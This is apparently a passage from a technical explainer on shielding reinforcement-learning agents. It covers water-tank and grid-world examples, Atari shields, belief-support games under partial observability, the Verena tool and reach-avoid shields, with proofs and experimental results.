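The constructed MDP may differ from the real one. Suppose the real tank never gains more than 1 litre per second, although the designer allowed for 2. Opening the valve at a reading of 95 would then be safe, since the level would still be below 99 litres three seconds later. The shield blocks it anyway, because a tank that can gain 2 litres per second could have produced the same readings so far. The shield interferes as little as possible given only the abstraction, but much of that interference may be unnecessary for the real tank.

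The theorem also does not guarantee the fewest corrections over a whole run. If the agent opens the valve at 92 litres, which the shield permits, and then tries to close it at each of the next two steps, the shield has to override it twice. A stricter shield that blocked the opening would have intervened once.

### Convergence and the shield's state

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any finite MDP, given enough exploration. To show that a shield preserves this guarantee, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the shield and the MDP into a product MDP, whose states are pairs of an MDP state and a shield state. A preemptive shield removes some actions from this product, and a post-posed shield changes the effects of some actions. The result is still an MDP, so the same algorithms converge on it.

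The argument holds only if the shield responds in the same way throughout training. It may choose replacement actions at random, but the probabilities must not change over time. A shield that is itself learning does not meet this condition. This is the case in the modes of *RECREG* that start without a model, so that paper needs its own convergence proofs.

The argument also depends on the agent being able to observe the shield's state. Suppose the tank agent sees only the water level, and at 50 litres it chooses "closed" while the valve is open. The valve closes if it has been open for three seconds, but the shield keeps it open if it has been open for only one. The same action in what looks to the agent like the same state can therefore have different results, so the agent is effectively learning in a POMDP. Penalties make this worse, because the agent is penalised when it chooses "closed"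 at 50 litres too early, which makes the action look bad even when it is allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider it an advantage of post-posed shields that the agent can ignore the shield entirely, but an agent that does so loses the convergence guarantee in a case like this.

The agent does not need the shield's state if the rule, such as "never touch a wall", concerns only the current label and that label determines the abstraction's state. The shield then needs no memory, and the agent can treat the shielded environment as an ordinary MDP with the original states.

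Even when the agent converges, it reaches only the best policy that the shield permits. If a coarse abstraction rules out the safe behaviour with the highest reward, the agent will never find it. The convergence guarantee is also of limited use for deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks estimate the value of actions, because these methods often have no convergence proof even without a shield.

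### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in simulation on a desktop computer. The 2018 conference version of their paper used a maze like the one in Pac-Man instead of the Atari game.

| Environment | Safety rule | Learning method | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes; at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | Q-learning with a table | 2 s |
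| 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | Q-learning with a table | 0.6 s |
| Car | No crashes into walls | Deep Q-network | 2 s |
| Seaquest (Atari) | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface without a diver while oxygen is sufficient | Deep Q-network | Not reported |
| Water tank | Level limits and valve wear | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | Under 1 s |
| Pac-Man maze (2018) | No collision with the ghost | Approximate Q-learning | Under 7 s |

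In the grid worlds, a robot moves north, south, east or west and earns a reward for visiting coloured regions in a set order. The shields used an exact model of each grid. Only the unshielded agents ever had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent trained with a large penalty for violations never reached the maximum reward, whereas a shielded agent with rankings of three actions did.

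On the 15×9 grid, where an opponent circled the centre, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path. Agents that ranked a single action, or received penalties for corrections, settled on longer routes. Krasowski and colleagues found the opposite for penalties on the quadrotor, so the choice of reward scheme seems to depend on the task and the algorithm.

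The car had to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The agent received the car's position and heading, while the shield received only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. This coarse label can be enough because the car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, which leaves plenty of room to turn away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

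In the tank, shielded and unshielded agents all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time. In the maze, the shielded agent cleared the board from the first episode.

These problems are small, and the designers had perfect models of the grids. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, and that safety does not have to slow learning down. They give little evidence of how hard it is to obtain a good abstraction of a real machine.

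### What Seaquest leaves out

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, collects divers and has to surface for air. The agent received only colour images of the screen. The shield also needed the depth, the remaining oxygen and the number of divers on board, which Alshiekh and colleagues took from the simulator's internal state. With the shield, the agent scored about as well as without it and never broke the rules.

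The Seaquest shield had a better source of information than the agent. It could read the oxygen level as a number, so it did not have to deal with hidden state. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* that the true state of an Atari game is 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers. The screen is only an observation computed from that state, so they consider a POMDP the most natural model for these games.

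A shield without access to the simulator would have to read the oxygen bar from the image. If it misread the bar, it would use the wrong label, and the correctness proof would no longer apply. The 2025 review likewise notes that shields in general cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a shield can protect an agent that works from images, provided the shield gets accurate facts from another source.

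Later Atari shields don't need a hand-written abstraction, but the same question arises. Giacobbe and colleagues first tested five kinds of trained agent against 43 safety properties, such as not letting a gun overheat. All the agents violated 24 of these properties, and only four properties held for every agent. Their shield then ran the emulator a few steps ahead from the current state and blocked any action that could lead to a violation within those steps. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent all violations of the properties they had classed as simple. But the method needs an emulator that can run from the exact current state, and an action that is safe for three steps may still make a later violation unavoidable.

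*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) looks ahead in a learned model of the game instead of the emulator. It can only bound the probability of predicting a violation correctly.

### Current software

Until recently, using a shield took a lot of engineering. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presented a tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, but users had to parse its output and connect it to their learning code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) removes this manual work with tempestpy, a Python library that works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning agents and simulated environments.

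The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold. For every state and action, the library computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It blocks actions with a risk above the threshold, and a threshold of zero gives an absolute shield. One wrapper implements preemptive shielding by passing a list of allowed actions to the learning algorithm, and another implements post-posed shielding. If no action meets the threshold, the preemptive wrapper allows the least risky ones, so the agent can always act, but the risk then exceeds the threshold.

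The library includes MinigridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile opponents, and generates their models automatically. In one of them, an opponent patrols the grid and the shield treats its moves as adversarial. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid being caught. The 2025 review describes a delivery drone threatened by a second drone. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it took many times longer and had collisions along the way. According to the review, shields can also slow learning, because unsafe experience sometimes helps an agent understand its task.

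The documentation page *Probabilistic Shielding* describes a Gymnasium wrapper that gives the agent a safety budget and allows only behaviour that stays within it. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for systems with continuous states, such as a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion. The tool divides the state space into cells and solves a safety game on them. No algorithm can always determine exactly which cells are reachable from which in systems this general, so the tool runs simulations from sample points in each cell.

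Sampling can miss rare transitions, which can make the shield unsafe, so Brorholt and colleagues recommend testing the finished shield statistically. The user also has to decide whether to count everything beyond the edge of the grid as safe. Doing so gives the agent more freedom, and does no harm if the only danger is that the ball comes to rest. In the water tank, it would repeat the mistake of leaving out reading 99.

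According to the 2025 review, the most advanced methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Tempest lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace the list with a more compact representation.

Outside MinigridSafe, the user of tempestpy also has to write a function that translates each of the agent's observations into a state of the model. For a grid world this may just mean copying the agent's coordinates, but for Seaquest it would mean extracting the oxygen level, the depth and the number of divers from an image. The function has to return one state for each observation, even if several states could produce that observation.

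## A robot that gets one biased altitude reading

With a coarse gauge, the tank controller could use more of the tank if it remembered earlier readings, but it could keep its safety rule without them. Some other safety rules are impossible to keep without memory. Pan, Wang and colleagues give an example in *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*.

A robot moves to the right, one unit per step, from x = 0 towards a wall at x = 7. The wall has two doors, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. At each step the robot can also climb or descend by any amount up to 1. It starts at an unknown altitude between 0 and 6, and it has to go through one of the doors.

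The robot always knows its horizontal position, but it gets only one altitude reading, from a beacon at x = 1. The reading is z = y + b, where y is the true altitude and b is a fixed bias of either +1 or −1. The robot does not know which value b has.

Suppose the beacon reports 1.5. The true altitude is then 0.5 or 2.5. Both are inside doors, so the robot can safely fly level without knowing which door it will go through. If the beacon reports 2.5, the true altitude is 1.5 or 3.5, and the robot will crash in either case if it flies level. It has to descend by 1, which brings it to 0.5 or 2.5.

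More generally, let w be the beacon's reading plus the robot's net climb since then. The altitude is always w − 1 or w + 1, and both are inside doors exactly when w is between 1 and 2. A winning strategy therefore steers w towards 1.5 as fast as it can:

u = max(−1, min(1, 1.5 − w)),

where u is the vertical move. If the robot flies level before the beacon, the highest possible reading is 7. The value of w then has to fall by 5.5, and the robot has six moves left in which to do it.

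A second beacon with the same bias would be useless, because its reading would always equal w, which the robot already knows. If the bias could change between readings, a second reading might reveal the altitude, but it would not strengthen the guarantee, because an adversary could keep the bias the same.

### Why the robot needs memory

A strategy without memory chooses each move from the current observation alone. That observation includes the beacon's reading at x = 1 but no information about altitude at later positions, so only the move made at the beacon can depend on the reading. Pan and colleagues prove that one such move is not enough.

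Suppose the robot flies level before the beacon. Each reading z from 1 to 5 then leaves two possible altitudes. Let a(z) be the move at the beacon, and let C be the sum of the five later moves, which are the same for every reading. To be safe, the robot needs z + a(z) + C to be between 1 and 2. Since a(z) can change this sum by at most 1, z + C has to be between 0 and 3. But z + C varies by 4 as z runs from 1 to 5, so it can't stay within those bounds for every reading.

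With C = −1.5, for instance, the robot can handle readings between 1.5 and 4.5. After a reading of 5, the best it can do is arrive at 1.5 or 3.5, and it hits the wall. A different first move shifts all the ambiguous readings by the same amount and leaves their range unchanged.

One more step of memory would be enough, because the move at x = 2 could then also depend on the reading, and the two moves together could absorb a range of just under 5.

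### The belief support and its update

Reif introduced a general method for safety games with finitely many states, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended it in 2007 to a much wider class of objectives. To apply it to the robot, we allow only the starting altitudes 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 5.5, and only the moves −1, 0 and +1. A state consists of the position, the altitude and the bias. There are twelve possible starting states, because each of the six altitudes can occur with either of two biases.

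The controller keeps track of its belief support B, the set of states that are still possible. After action a and observation o, the new belief support is

update(B, a, o) = { s′ : a can lead from some s in B to s′ } ∩ { s′ : f(s′) = o },

where f is the observation function. The first set contains every state the process could have moved to, and the second contains every state that fits the observation. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that repeating this update gives exactly the states consistent with the whole history, so the controller can discard the history itself.

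If the robot flies level to the beacon, eight readings are possible:

| Reading | Possible altitudes | Net move needed before the wall |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | none, or up 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | down 1 or up 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 and 2.5 | none |
| 2.5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | down 1 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 and 4.5 | down 2 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 and 5.5 | down 3 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | down 2 or down 4 |
| 6.5 | 5.5 | down 3 or down 5 |

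Extreme readings reveal the bias. A reading of 6.5 could mean an altitude of 5.5 or 7.5, but the robot cannot have been as high as 7.5, so its altitude was 5.5 and the reading was 1 too high.

The update uses both the observation and the controller's own action, which is easy to overlook. Gripon and Serre (2009), in *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information*, study a more general game with a similar update. An earlier version of their paper also covered players who do not observe their own actions, but Chatterjee and Doyen pointed out that the constructions for that case were wrong.

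The formula applies when each state produces only one observation. The beacon meets this condition because its bias is part of the state. A noisier sensor may give different readings in the same state, so Chatterjee and colleagues make the reading part of the state. The environment then chooses the reading along with its other choices.

### The game over belief supports

The belief supports are the positions of a new game. In each round, the controller picks an action, the environment picks an observation that could follow it, and the update gives the next belief support. A belief support is safe only if all the states in it are safe. The controller can always compute where it is in this game, so nothing is hidden from it, and the procedure that solved the water tank finds the winning region W. The safe actions are

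allowed(B) = { a : update(B, a, o) ∈ W for every observation o that can follow a }.

An action is therefore safe only if every belief support it could lead to is winning.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the controller can win the original game exactly when it can win the new one. If it can win the new game, it can play the same strategy in the original by updating its belief support as it goes. For the converse, suppose a strategy for the original game could lead to a belief support that contains an unsafe state. Every state in a belief support is the end of some possible run with the same actions and observations. So some run under that strategy reaches the unsafe state, which means the strategy is not winning.

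Their theorem covers rules that depend only on what the controller observes. The robot's rule depends on whether it has hit the wall, which its observations at x = 7 do not show. Hidden conditions need more complicated constructions for general objectives, but for safety it is enough to treat a belief support as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

The robot's game can be solved backwards from the wall. At x = 7, the only safe belief supports are those with no altitudes other than 0.5 and 2.5. (The bias no longer matters after the beacon, so altitudes are enough.) One step earlier, at x = 6, the largest winning sets are:

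- {−0.5, 1.5}, where the robot has to climb,
- {0.5, 2.5}, where it has to fly level,
- {1.5, 3.5}, where it has to descend.

The set {0.5, 1.5} is losing, although the robot would be safe if it knew its true altitude. It would have to fly level from 0.5 and climb or descend from 1.5. No single move works for both, so checking that each possible state is winning on its own isn't enough.

One of the winning strategies is again the most permissive. *Computing Weakest Strategies for Safety Games of Imperfect Information* (2009) calls it the weakest strategy and says that it exists whenever the game can be won and includes all other winning strategies.

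*Games with Imperfect Information* argues that letting the environment know the hidden state and use it against the robot, though unrealistic, doesn't change whether a winning strategy exists. The strategy has to survive every possible run, and an environment that knows nothing could still make the most damaging moves by chance. Chatterjee and colleagues add that the environment doesn't need much memory either, since it can defeat any strategy that isn't winning by knowing only the current state and the number of steps played.

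### Antichains

If a belief support is winning, so is every nonempty subset of it. The controller can use the same strategy for the subset, because every run possible from the subset is also possible from the larger set.

Storing only the largest winning sets is therefore enough. At x = 6, the five altitudes from −0.5 to 3.5 have 31 nonempty subsets. Eight of these are winning, and each is contained in one of the three pairs listed above. The saving grows quickly with the size of the sets, since one winning set of 20 states represents more than a million belief supports.

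An antichain is a collection of sets in which none contains another. The 2007 algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues works directly on antichains, without building the whole game over belief supports. In each backward step, it finds the largest sets B for which there is an action a such that, for every observation o, update(B, a, o) is contained in a stored set.

*Alpaga* (Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) presents a tool based on this algorithm. It stores a strategy as a list of sets, each with an action. The controller finds a listed set that contains its current belief support and takes that set's action. In a safety game, it can use any matching entry. For example, a robot that knows it is at altitude 1.5 at x = 6 can use the entry for {−0.5, 1.5} and climb, or the entry for {1.5, 3.5} and descend. For more general objectives, a rank attached to each entry determines which one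 to use.

Antichains reduce the storage, but a single backward step can still be slow. Berwanger and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for computing this step, and they expect the time to grow exponentially with the number of observations. Their tool uses binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that can represent many sets at once. They tested the tool on two computer processes that share a resource and cannot see each other's private variables. The processes must never use the resource at the same time, and neither may wait forever. The tool found a strategy that corresponds to Peterson's protocol, a classic solution to this problem.

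### What hidden information costs

A fully observed safety game can be solved in time proportional to its size. When states are hidden, a game with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Berwanger and Doyen (2008) show in *On the Power of Imperfect Information* that solving safety games with imperfect information is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore avoid exponential time in general.

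An older proof, for games about reaching a goal, illustrates where the difficulty comes from. The idea is due to Reif, and Chatterjee and colleagues work it out in detail. In their game, the controller has to simulate a computation on a long tape of symbols, announcing the symbol at the current position at each step. The game is too small to store the whole tape, so it can't check every announcement. The environment picks one cell at the start and tracks only that one. If the controller announces the wrong symbol for that cell, it loses. Since the controller doesn't know which cell is being tracked, it has to announce the symbols in all of them correctly. A small game can therefore force the controller to carry out a computation that passes through exponentially many configurations.

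Berwanger and Doyen extend the result to safety by using hidden information to build counters that can count to numbers exponentially larger than their own size. Such a counter can serve as a deadline, and reaching a goal before a deadline is a safety requirement.

A simple game graph does not help much. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) shows that reaching a goal remains EXPTIME-hard even on graphs that score very low on two standard measures of how complicated their cycles are. Games with no cycles are somewhat easier. *The Complexity Partial Observation Parity Games* shows that they are PSPACE-complete, so they can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though the time may still be exponential. The grid version of the robot's game has no cycles, because the robot only moves right and the game ends at the wall.

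The problem becomes harder still if the environment also has limited information and both players move at the same time. Gripon and Serre prove that deciding whether a player can reach a goal with probability one then takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

These are all worst cases, and many belief supports may never occur. The robot's twelve starting states have 4,095 nonempty subsets, but if it flies level to the beacon, only eight belief supports are possible when it arrives.

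### When it helps to randomise

A strategy is sure winning if every possible run meets the objective, and almost-sure winning if the objective holds with probability one. When information is hidden, the two can differ for objectives such as reaching a goal.

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. In each round, the environment moves to one of two states that the controller can't tell apart. In one state, action a leads to the goal and action b leads to another round. In the other, the effects are swapped. The environment can defeat any fixed plan by always picking the state in which the next planned action fails. But a controller that tosses a coin each round is right half the time, whatever the environment does. Its chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is below one in a thousand, and it reaches the goal with probability one.

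The robot still has no sure winning strategy, because the coin could come up wrong forever. The environment has none either, because it cannot rule out a lucky guess by the robot. In a fully observed game, by contrast, one of the two players always has a sure winning strategy.

For safety, sure and almost-sure winning coincide even when information is hidden. Suppose the robot is at x = 6 with belief support {0.5, 1.5} and tosses a coin to decide whether to fly level or descend. It crashes with probability one half at either altitude, so the position is still not winning. The coin does improve the odds against an adversary, since any fixed move is certain to fail for at least one of the two altitudes.

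### The most precise abstraction

Belief supports form a deterministic automaton, like the abstraction of the water tank. The update gives the next state, and an empty result means the observation is impossible under the model.

This automaton is the most precise abstraction for a given observation function. A belief support is nonempty exactly when some real run matches the history, so the automaton allows exactly the sequences of actions and observations that the process can produce. Every valid abstraction must allow at least these sequences, so a coarser one can remove some of the controller's winning positions but never add any.

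The same is true of a controller whose memory is less precise than the belief support. It must allow for a larger set of states after the same history, and larger sets are harder to win from. This is why the tank controller with the coarse gauge could win from fewer water levels when it remembered only the last reading.

Tracking only a range of altitudes is too coarse for the robot. Pan and colleagues consider a controller that stores only that the altitude is between w − 1 and w + 1. This range does contain the true altitude, but at w = 1.5 it runs from 0.5 to 2.5, and much of that is in front of the wall. The range is always 2 units wide and each door is only 1 unit wide, so no strategy can be proved safe from this information. The tank's level could be anywhere in its range, but the robot can only be at one of the two ends of its own. If the beacon's bias could take any value between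 −1 and +1, the range would be the exact belief support, and the robot would have no winning strategy.

Even a controller that remembers w and allows for both altitudes is slightly imprecise, because an extreme reading leaves only one possible altitude and w alone does not record this. The imprecision makes no difference with the wall at x = 7. But if the wall were at x = 4, a robot that tracked its exact belief support could still always get through a door. It would descend by 1 before the beacon and have just enough moves left afterwards, namely three. A robot that always allowed for both altitudes could guarantee this only if the wall were at x = 6 or further away.

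### Epistemic certificates

With real-valued altitudes, almost every reading produces a different belief support, so an algorithm cannot list them all. Pan and colleagues instead describe infinitely many sets with one formula. For the robot after the beacon, the formula is

(b = +1 and y = w − 1) or (b = −1 and y = w + 1).

An epistemic support relation assigns to each memory value m the set of states that may be possible when the controller's memory is m. This set may be larger than the exact belief support, as it is after an extreme reading, but it must include every state that is actually possible.

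To prove a strategy safe, they combine the relation with a set Φ of winning memory values. The two form an epistemic certificate if they meet three conditions:

1. The initial memory value is in Φ, and its set contains every possible starting state.
2. For every memory value in Φ, all the states in its set are safe.
3. Take any memory value in Φ and any state in its set. Whatever the environment does after the strategy's action, the updated memory value is in Φ, and its set contains the new state.

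The first condition ensures that the true state is in the controller's set at the start, and the third ensures that it stays there at every step. The second condition then guarantees that the true state is always safe. A computer can check the conditions one step at a time, without considering whole histories.

For the robot, Φ follows from the number of moves left. At position x there are 7 − x moves before the wall, and each can change w by at most 1. The robot can therefore still bring w between 1 and 2 exactly when

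x − 6 < w < 9 − x.

At the beacon, this allows any w between −5 and 8, which covers all possible readings. At x = 6, it allows only w between 0 and 3.

The same inequality would be enough for a shield, which would allow every move that keeps w in the permitted range at the next position. If w = 2.5, the agent could choose any move at x = 3, could not climb by 0.5 or more at x = 5, and would have to descend by more than 0.5 at x = 6.

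### How Verena finds what to remember

In the robot example, a person can see fairly easily that w is the right thing to remember. Pan and colleagues built a tool called Verena that finds such a memory automatically, in two phases.

In the first phase, Verena computes the exact belief support for every history up to some small number of steps. It also works backwards to check whether the controller can stay safe for that many steps. If the controller cannot, the game has no winning strategy, and Verena stops with a proof of this. Otherwise, it finds belief supports whose formulas have the same form. For example, after a reading of 1.5, the altitude is 1.5 − 1 or 1.5 + 1, and after a reading of 2.5, it is 2.5 − 1 or 2.5 + 1. Verena replaces the number that differs with a memory variable, which gives the formula with w. If the belief supports have several forms, Verena uses one formula for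 each form and an extra variable to record which one applies.

In the second phase, Verena solves a fully observed safety game over the memory values. The controller picks an action, the environment picks an observation, and the controller then picks its next memory value, which must account for every state that is still possible. Verena handles the memory values and actions as formulas instead of listing them, so there can be infinitely many of both. If it finds no winning strategy, the memory may be too coarse, so it returns to the first phase and considers longer histories.

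A small change in what a controller observes can change what it has to remember. Pan and colleagues show this with a program that sends data through a network of unknown capacity. If the sending rate reaches the capacity, some data is lost. The program has to keep raising the rate until it reaches the capacity, but the rate must never exceed the capacity by more than 1.

When the program learns of losses immediately, Verena finds that a lower and an upper bound on the capacity are enough. If the capacity is known to be above a, the program tries a + 1. Success raises the lower bound to a + 1, and a loss shows that the capacity is at most a + 1, so the program stays at that rate. When the program learns of losses one step late, it must also store the last rate it tried, because it has no information yet on whether that rate was too high. Verena adds a variable for this, and the resulting strategy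 waits for that information before trying a higher rate.

The main test had 30 games with real-valued states and actions, 20 of which the controller could win. Verena gave the right answer for 29 of the games, with a median time of 15.6 seconds and a limit of 300 seconds per game.

| Type of game | What the controller cannot observe directly | Solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight | Exact position, disturbances | 6 of 6 | 20.2 s |
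| Robot navigation | Exact or current position | 10 of 10 | 26.2 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | Whether it has touched down | 4 of 4 | 60.4 s |
| Network traffic | Capacity and buffer state | 9 of 10 | 3.8 s |

Pan and colleagues also added 15 games with finitely many actions and removed parts of the method to test which mattered. The full version solved 44 of the 45 games. When the memory values no longer carried information about the hidden state, it solved only 6. With a simpler memory that stored the last observation, it solved 22. Storing the last two raised this to 27, and storing three did not help further. On the games with finitely many actions, Verena's running time grew much more slowly with the number of actions than that of SPIAR, an earlier tool that has to represent each action separately.

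Verena may run forever on some games. This is unavoidable because the problem is undecidable for infinite-state games, even when the controller can see everything. The current version also works only with linear arithmetic, so it can't handle a model that multiplies two unknown quantities. In the main test, it failed once, while simplifying a large formula in the second phase. This step is likely to be a bottleneck for bigger problems.

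A certificate also depends on the model of the sensor. The robot's proof assumes a bias of exactly 1 in either direction. The strategy that steers w to 1.5 still works for any bias between 0.5 and 1.5. A strategy that stopped at w = 1.01 would have an equally valid certificate, but it would hit the wall if the bias were 1.02.

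## Grid worlds that the agent sees only in part

Verena computes a complete strategy in advance. A shield based on belief supports instead leaves the strategy to a learning agent and removes only the actions that could go wrong. Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested such shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), with agents that had to learn six tasks on small grids:

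| Task | The agent has to | It must never | What it cannot fully observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Find the exit of a maze | Step on a trap | Its own position |
| Refuel | Drive to the opposite corner | Hit an obstacle or run out of energy | Its position and battery level |
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock | Collect a dangerous rock | Which rocks are dangerous |
| Evade | Reach an escape door | Let a faster robot catch it | The robot, beyond a short range |
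| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner | Get caught by patrolling robots | Where the patrols are |
| Intercept | Meet another robot | Let that robot leave the grid | The robot, over most of the grid |

Rewards are rare in these tasks. In Obstacle, the agent receives 1,000 for reaching the exit, −1,000 for stepping on a trap and −1 for every move. Until it first finds the exit, it has no sign that it is getting closer.

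### Reach-avoid specifications

Each task has a reach-avoid specification, which consists of a set AVOID of bad states and a set REACH of goal states. A strategy is winning if it visits AVOID with probability zero and REACH with probability one.

The second condition is a liveness property, which the agent has to meet only almost surely. *Revelations* (2024) describes another way liveness differs from safety. If strategies for a POMDP can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to one, some strategy makes it exactly one. This can fail for reaching a goal, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether strategies can bring the probability of reaching the goal arbitrarily close to one.

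For reach-avoid specifications, as for safety, whether a strategy can win depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Two beliefs with the same support are therefore either both winning or both losing. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses this to define a shield as a map from belief supports to sets of allowed actions. The formula is the same as for the robot and the two doors, except that the agent must now also be able to reach the goal from every belief support in the winning set W. A state estimator updates the belief support after each step and passes it to the shield, and can also pass it to the agent as an extra input.

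### Dead ends and fair agents

Suppose an agent's first move takes it into one of three regions. Region A is safe but has no path to the goal. In region B, every path leads to the goal. Region C has a shorter path to the goal but carries a small, unavoidable risk of reaching a bad state. A shield that only avoids bad states blocks C and allows A. An agent that explores at random then spends half its episodes in A, where it can learn nothing about the goal. A reach-avoid shield blocks both A and C.

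Real tasks have dead ends of this kind too. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that drains its battery before it reaches its destination. If the drone has landed by the time the battery runs out, it has not broken any rule about collisions, but it can no longer deliver anything.

Carr and colleagues also warn that an avoid shield may block every action. Their definition permits this because it limits which actions a shield allows but does not require it to allow any. This cannot happen if W is deadlock-free, meaning that every belief support in W has an action that is certain to lead back into W. That is enough for a pure safety rule, but a reach-avoid specification also requires W to be productive, meaning that for each state in the belief support, some sequence of allowed actions can lead from it to the goal.

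A productive region keeps the goal reachable but does not make the agent go there. In Avoid, an unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner that the patrols never visit. It lost one point on each of 100 steps, earning −100 per episode, when the best possible result was 991. A reach-avoid shield also allows this behaviour, as long as the agent can still get safely from the corner to the goal.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent is fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any belief support it visits infinitely often. Junges and colleagues prove that a fair agent that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability one. If the agent takes each allowed action with at least some fixed positive probability, its chance of reaching the goal within a certain number of steps never falls below some positive value, so its chance of missing the goal forever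 is zero.

An agent that still explores at random is fair, but a trained agent that always takes the action it rates highest may not be. The trained agent can therefore lose this guarantee while remaining safe.

The theorem does not limit the number of steps, even for a fair agent. In Evade, an agent that chose at random among the allowed actions reached the door in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% for a random agent without a shield. If the task has a deadline, the designer can add it to the specification and compute a shield for the new specification.

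### How accurate the model has to be

The designer may not know the true transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and may have only a model with probabilities P′. Carr and colleagues show what the model has to get right for each kind of shield:

- An avoid shield is valid if P(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies P′(s′ | s, a) > 0. The model must contain every real transition and may contain others.
- A reach-avoid shield is valid if P(s′ | s, a) > 0 exactly when P′(s′ | s, a) > 0. The model must contain every real transition and no others.

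(One sentence in the paper reverses the first condition, but its definition and theorem have it this way round.)

An example with three states shows why invented transitions matter. A robot in a hall can go left into a closet or right to the exit. The closet has no other door, so once inside, the robot can only push against the back wall. Suppose the model wrongly includes a small chance that pushing opens a way to the exit. In the model, a robot that keeps pushing gets out with probability one, so the shield allows the robot to go left, and the real robot stays in the closet pushing forever.

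Invented transitions are a problem for the reach-avoid guarantee but not for an avoid shield. The reach-avoid guarantee relies on chance being fair, so an invented transition can count as an extra opportunity to succeed. An avoid shield is computed as if an adversary controlled chance, and an invented transition only gives that adversary another option.

A reach-avoid shield built from a model that has all the real transitions plus some extra ones still keeps the agent out of bad states, because every real run is also a run of the model. However, it no longer guarantees that the agent reaches the goal. If the model leaves out a real transition, neither guarantee holds.

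When designers are unsure whether a robot's wheels can slip, the cautious choice for safety is to include slipping in the model. But if the wheels never slip, a route that is certain to reach the goal eventually in the model may never reach it in reality. Both conditions also assume that the model has the right states and observations.

### Finding winning regions with a solver

The Obstacle grid has 37 states but more than a billion belief supports. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them by turning the search for a strategy into a logical formula. They give the formula to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for variable values that make it true.

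They begin with strategies that have no memory. The formula has three kinds of variable:

- A(o, a) is true if the strategy may take action a after observation o.
- C(s) is true if the true state can be s at some point.
- R(s) is a number called the rank of s.

The values have to meet four conditions:

1. After every observation, the strategy may take at least one action.
2. C(s) is false for every bad state.
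3. If C(s) is true and the strategy may take action a in s, then C(s′) is true for every state s′ that a can lead to.
4. If C(s) is true and s is not a goal state, some action that the strategy may take can lead from s to a state of lower rank.

The second and third conditions keep the strategy safe. The fourth rules out dead ends, because a path along which the rank keeps falling can only end at the goal. When the solver finds a solution, the states for which C is true form one winning belief support for each observation.

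However, the agent needs memory to win from many winning belief supports. Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent observes only the directions it can move in. Cells 1 to 5 form a corridor from west to east. Three passages lead south from it: from cell 1 through cell 6 to cell 9, from cell 3 through cell 7 to cell 10, and from cell 5 through cell 8 to cell 11. Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad.

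An agent that knows it is in cell 1 or cell 5 can win without memory. It moves inward from the end of the corridor, then moves east or west at random until it sees the junction at cell 3, and then goes south twice. An agent that is in cell 6 or cell 8 cannot win without memory, because those cells look the same as cell 7. The agent has to go north from cells 6 and 8 to stay out of danger, but south from cell 7 to reach the goal.

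Junges and colleagues solve this with shortcuts. Once the solver has found the strategy for cells 1 and 5, they add an action that stands for "follow that strategy from now on". The action leads to the goal from every state where the strategy wins and to a bad state from every other state. In the second round, the solver finds that an agent in cell 6 or cell 8 can go north and then take the shortcut. Switching to an earlier strategy is a form of memory, although the solver searches only for simple strategies in each round.

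The full procedure repeats this until the solver finds nothing new:

1. Start with the goal states as the winning region.
2. Ask the solver for a strategy that wins from a belief support outside the region, with shortcuts to everything found so far.
3. Add the new winning belief supports, and store only the largest sets.
4. Go back to step 2.

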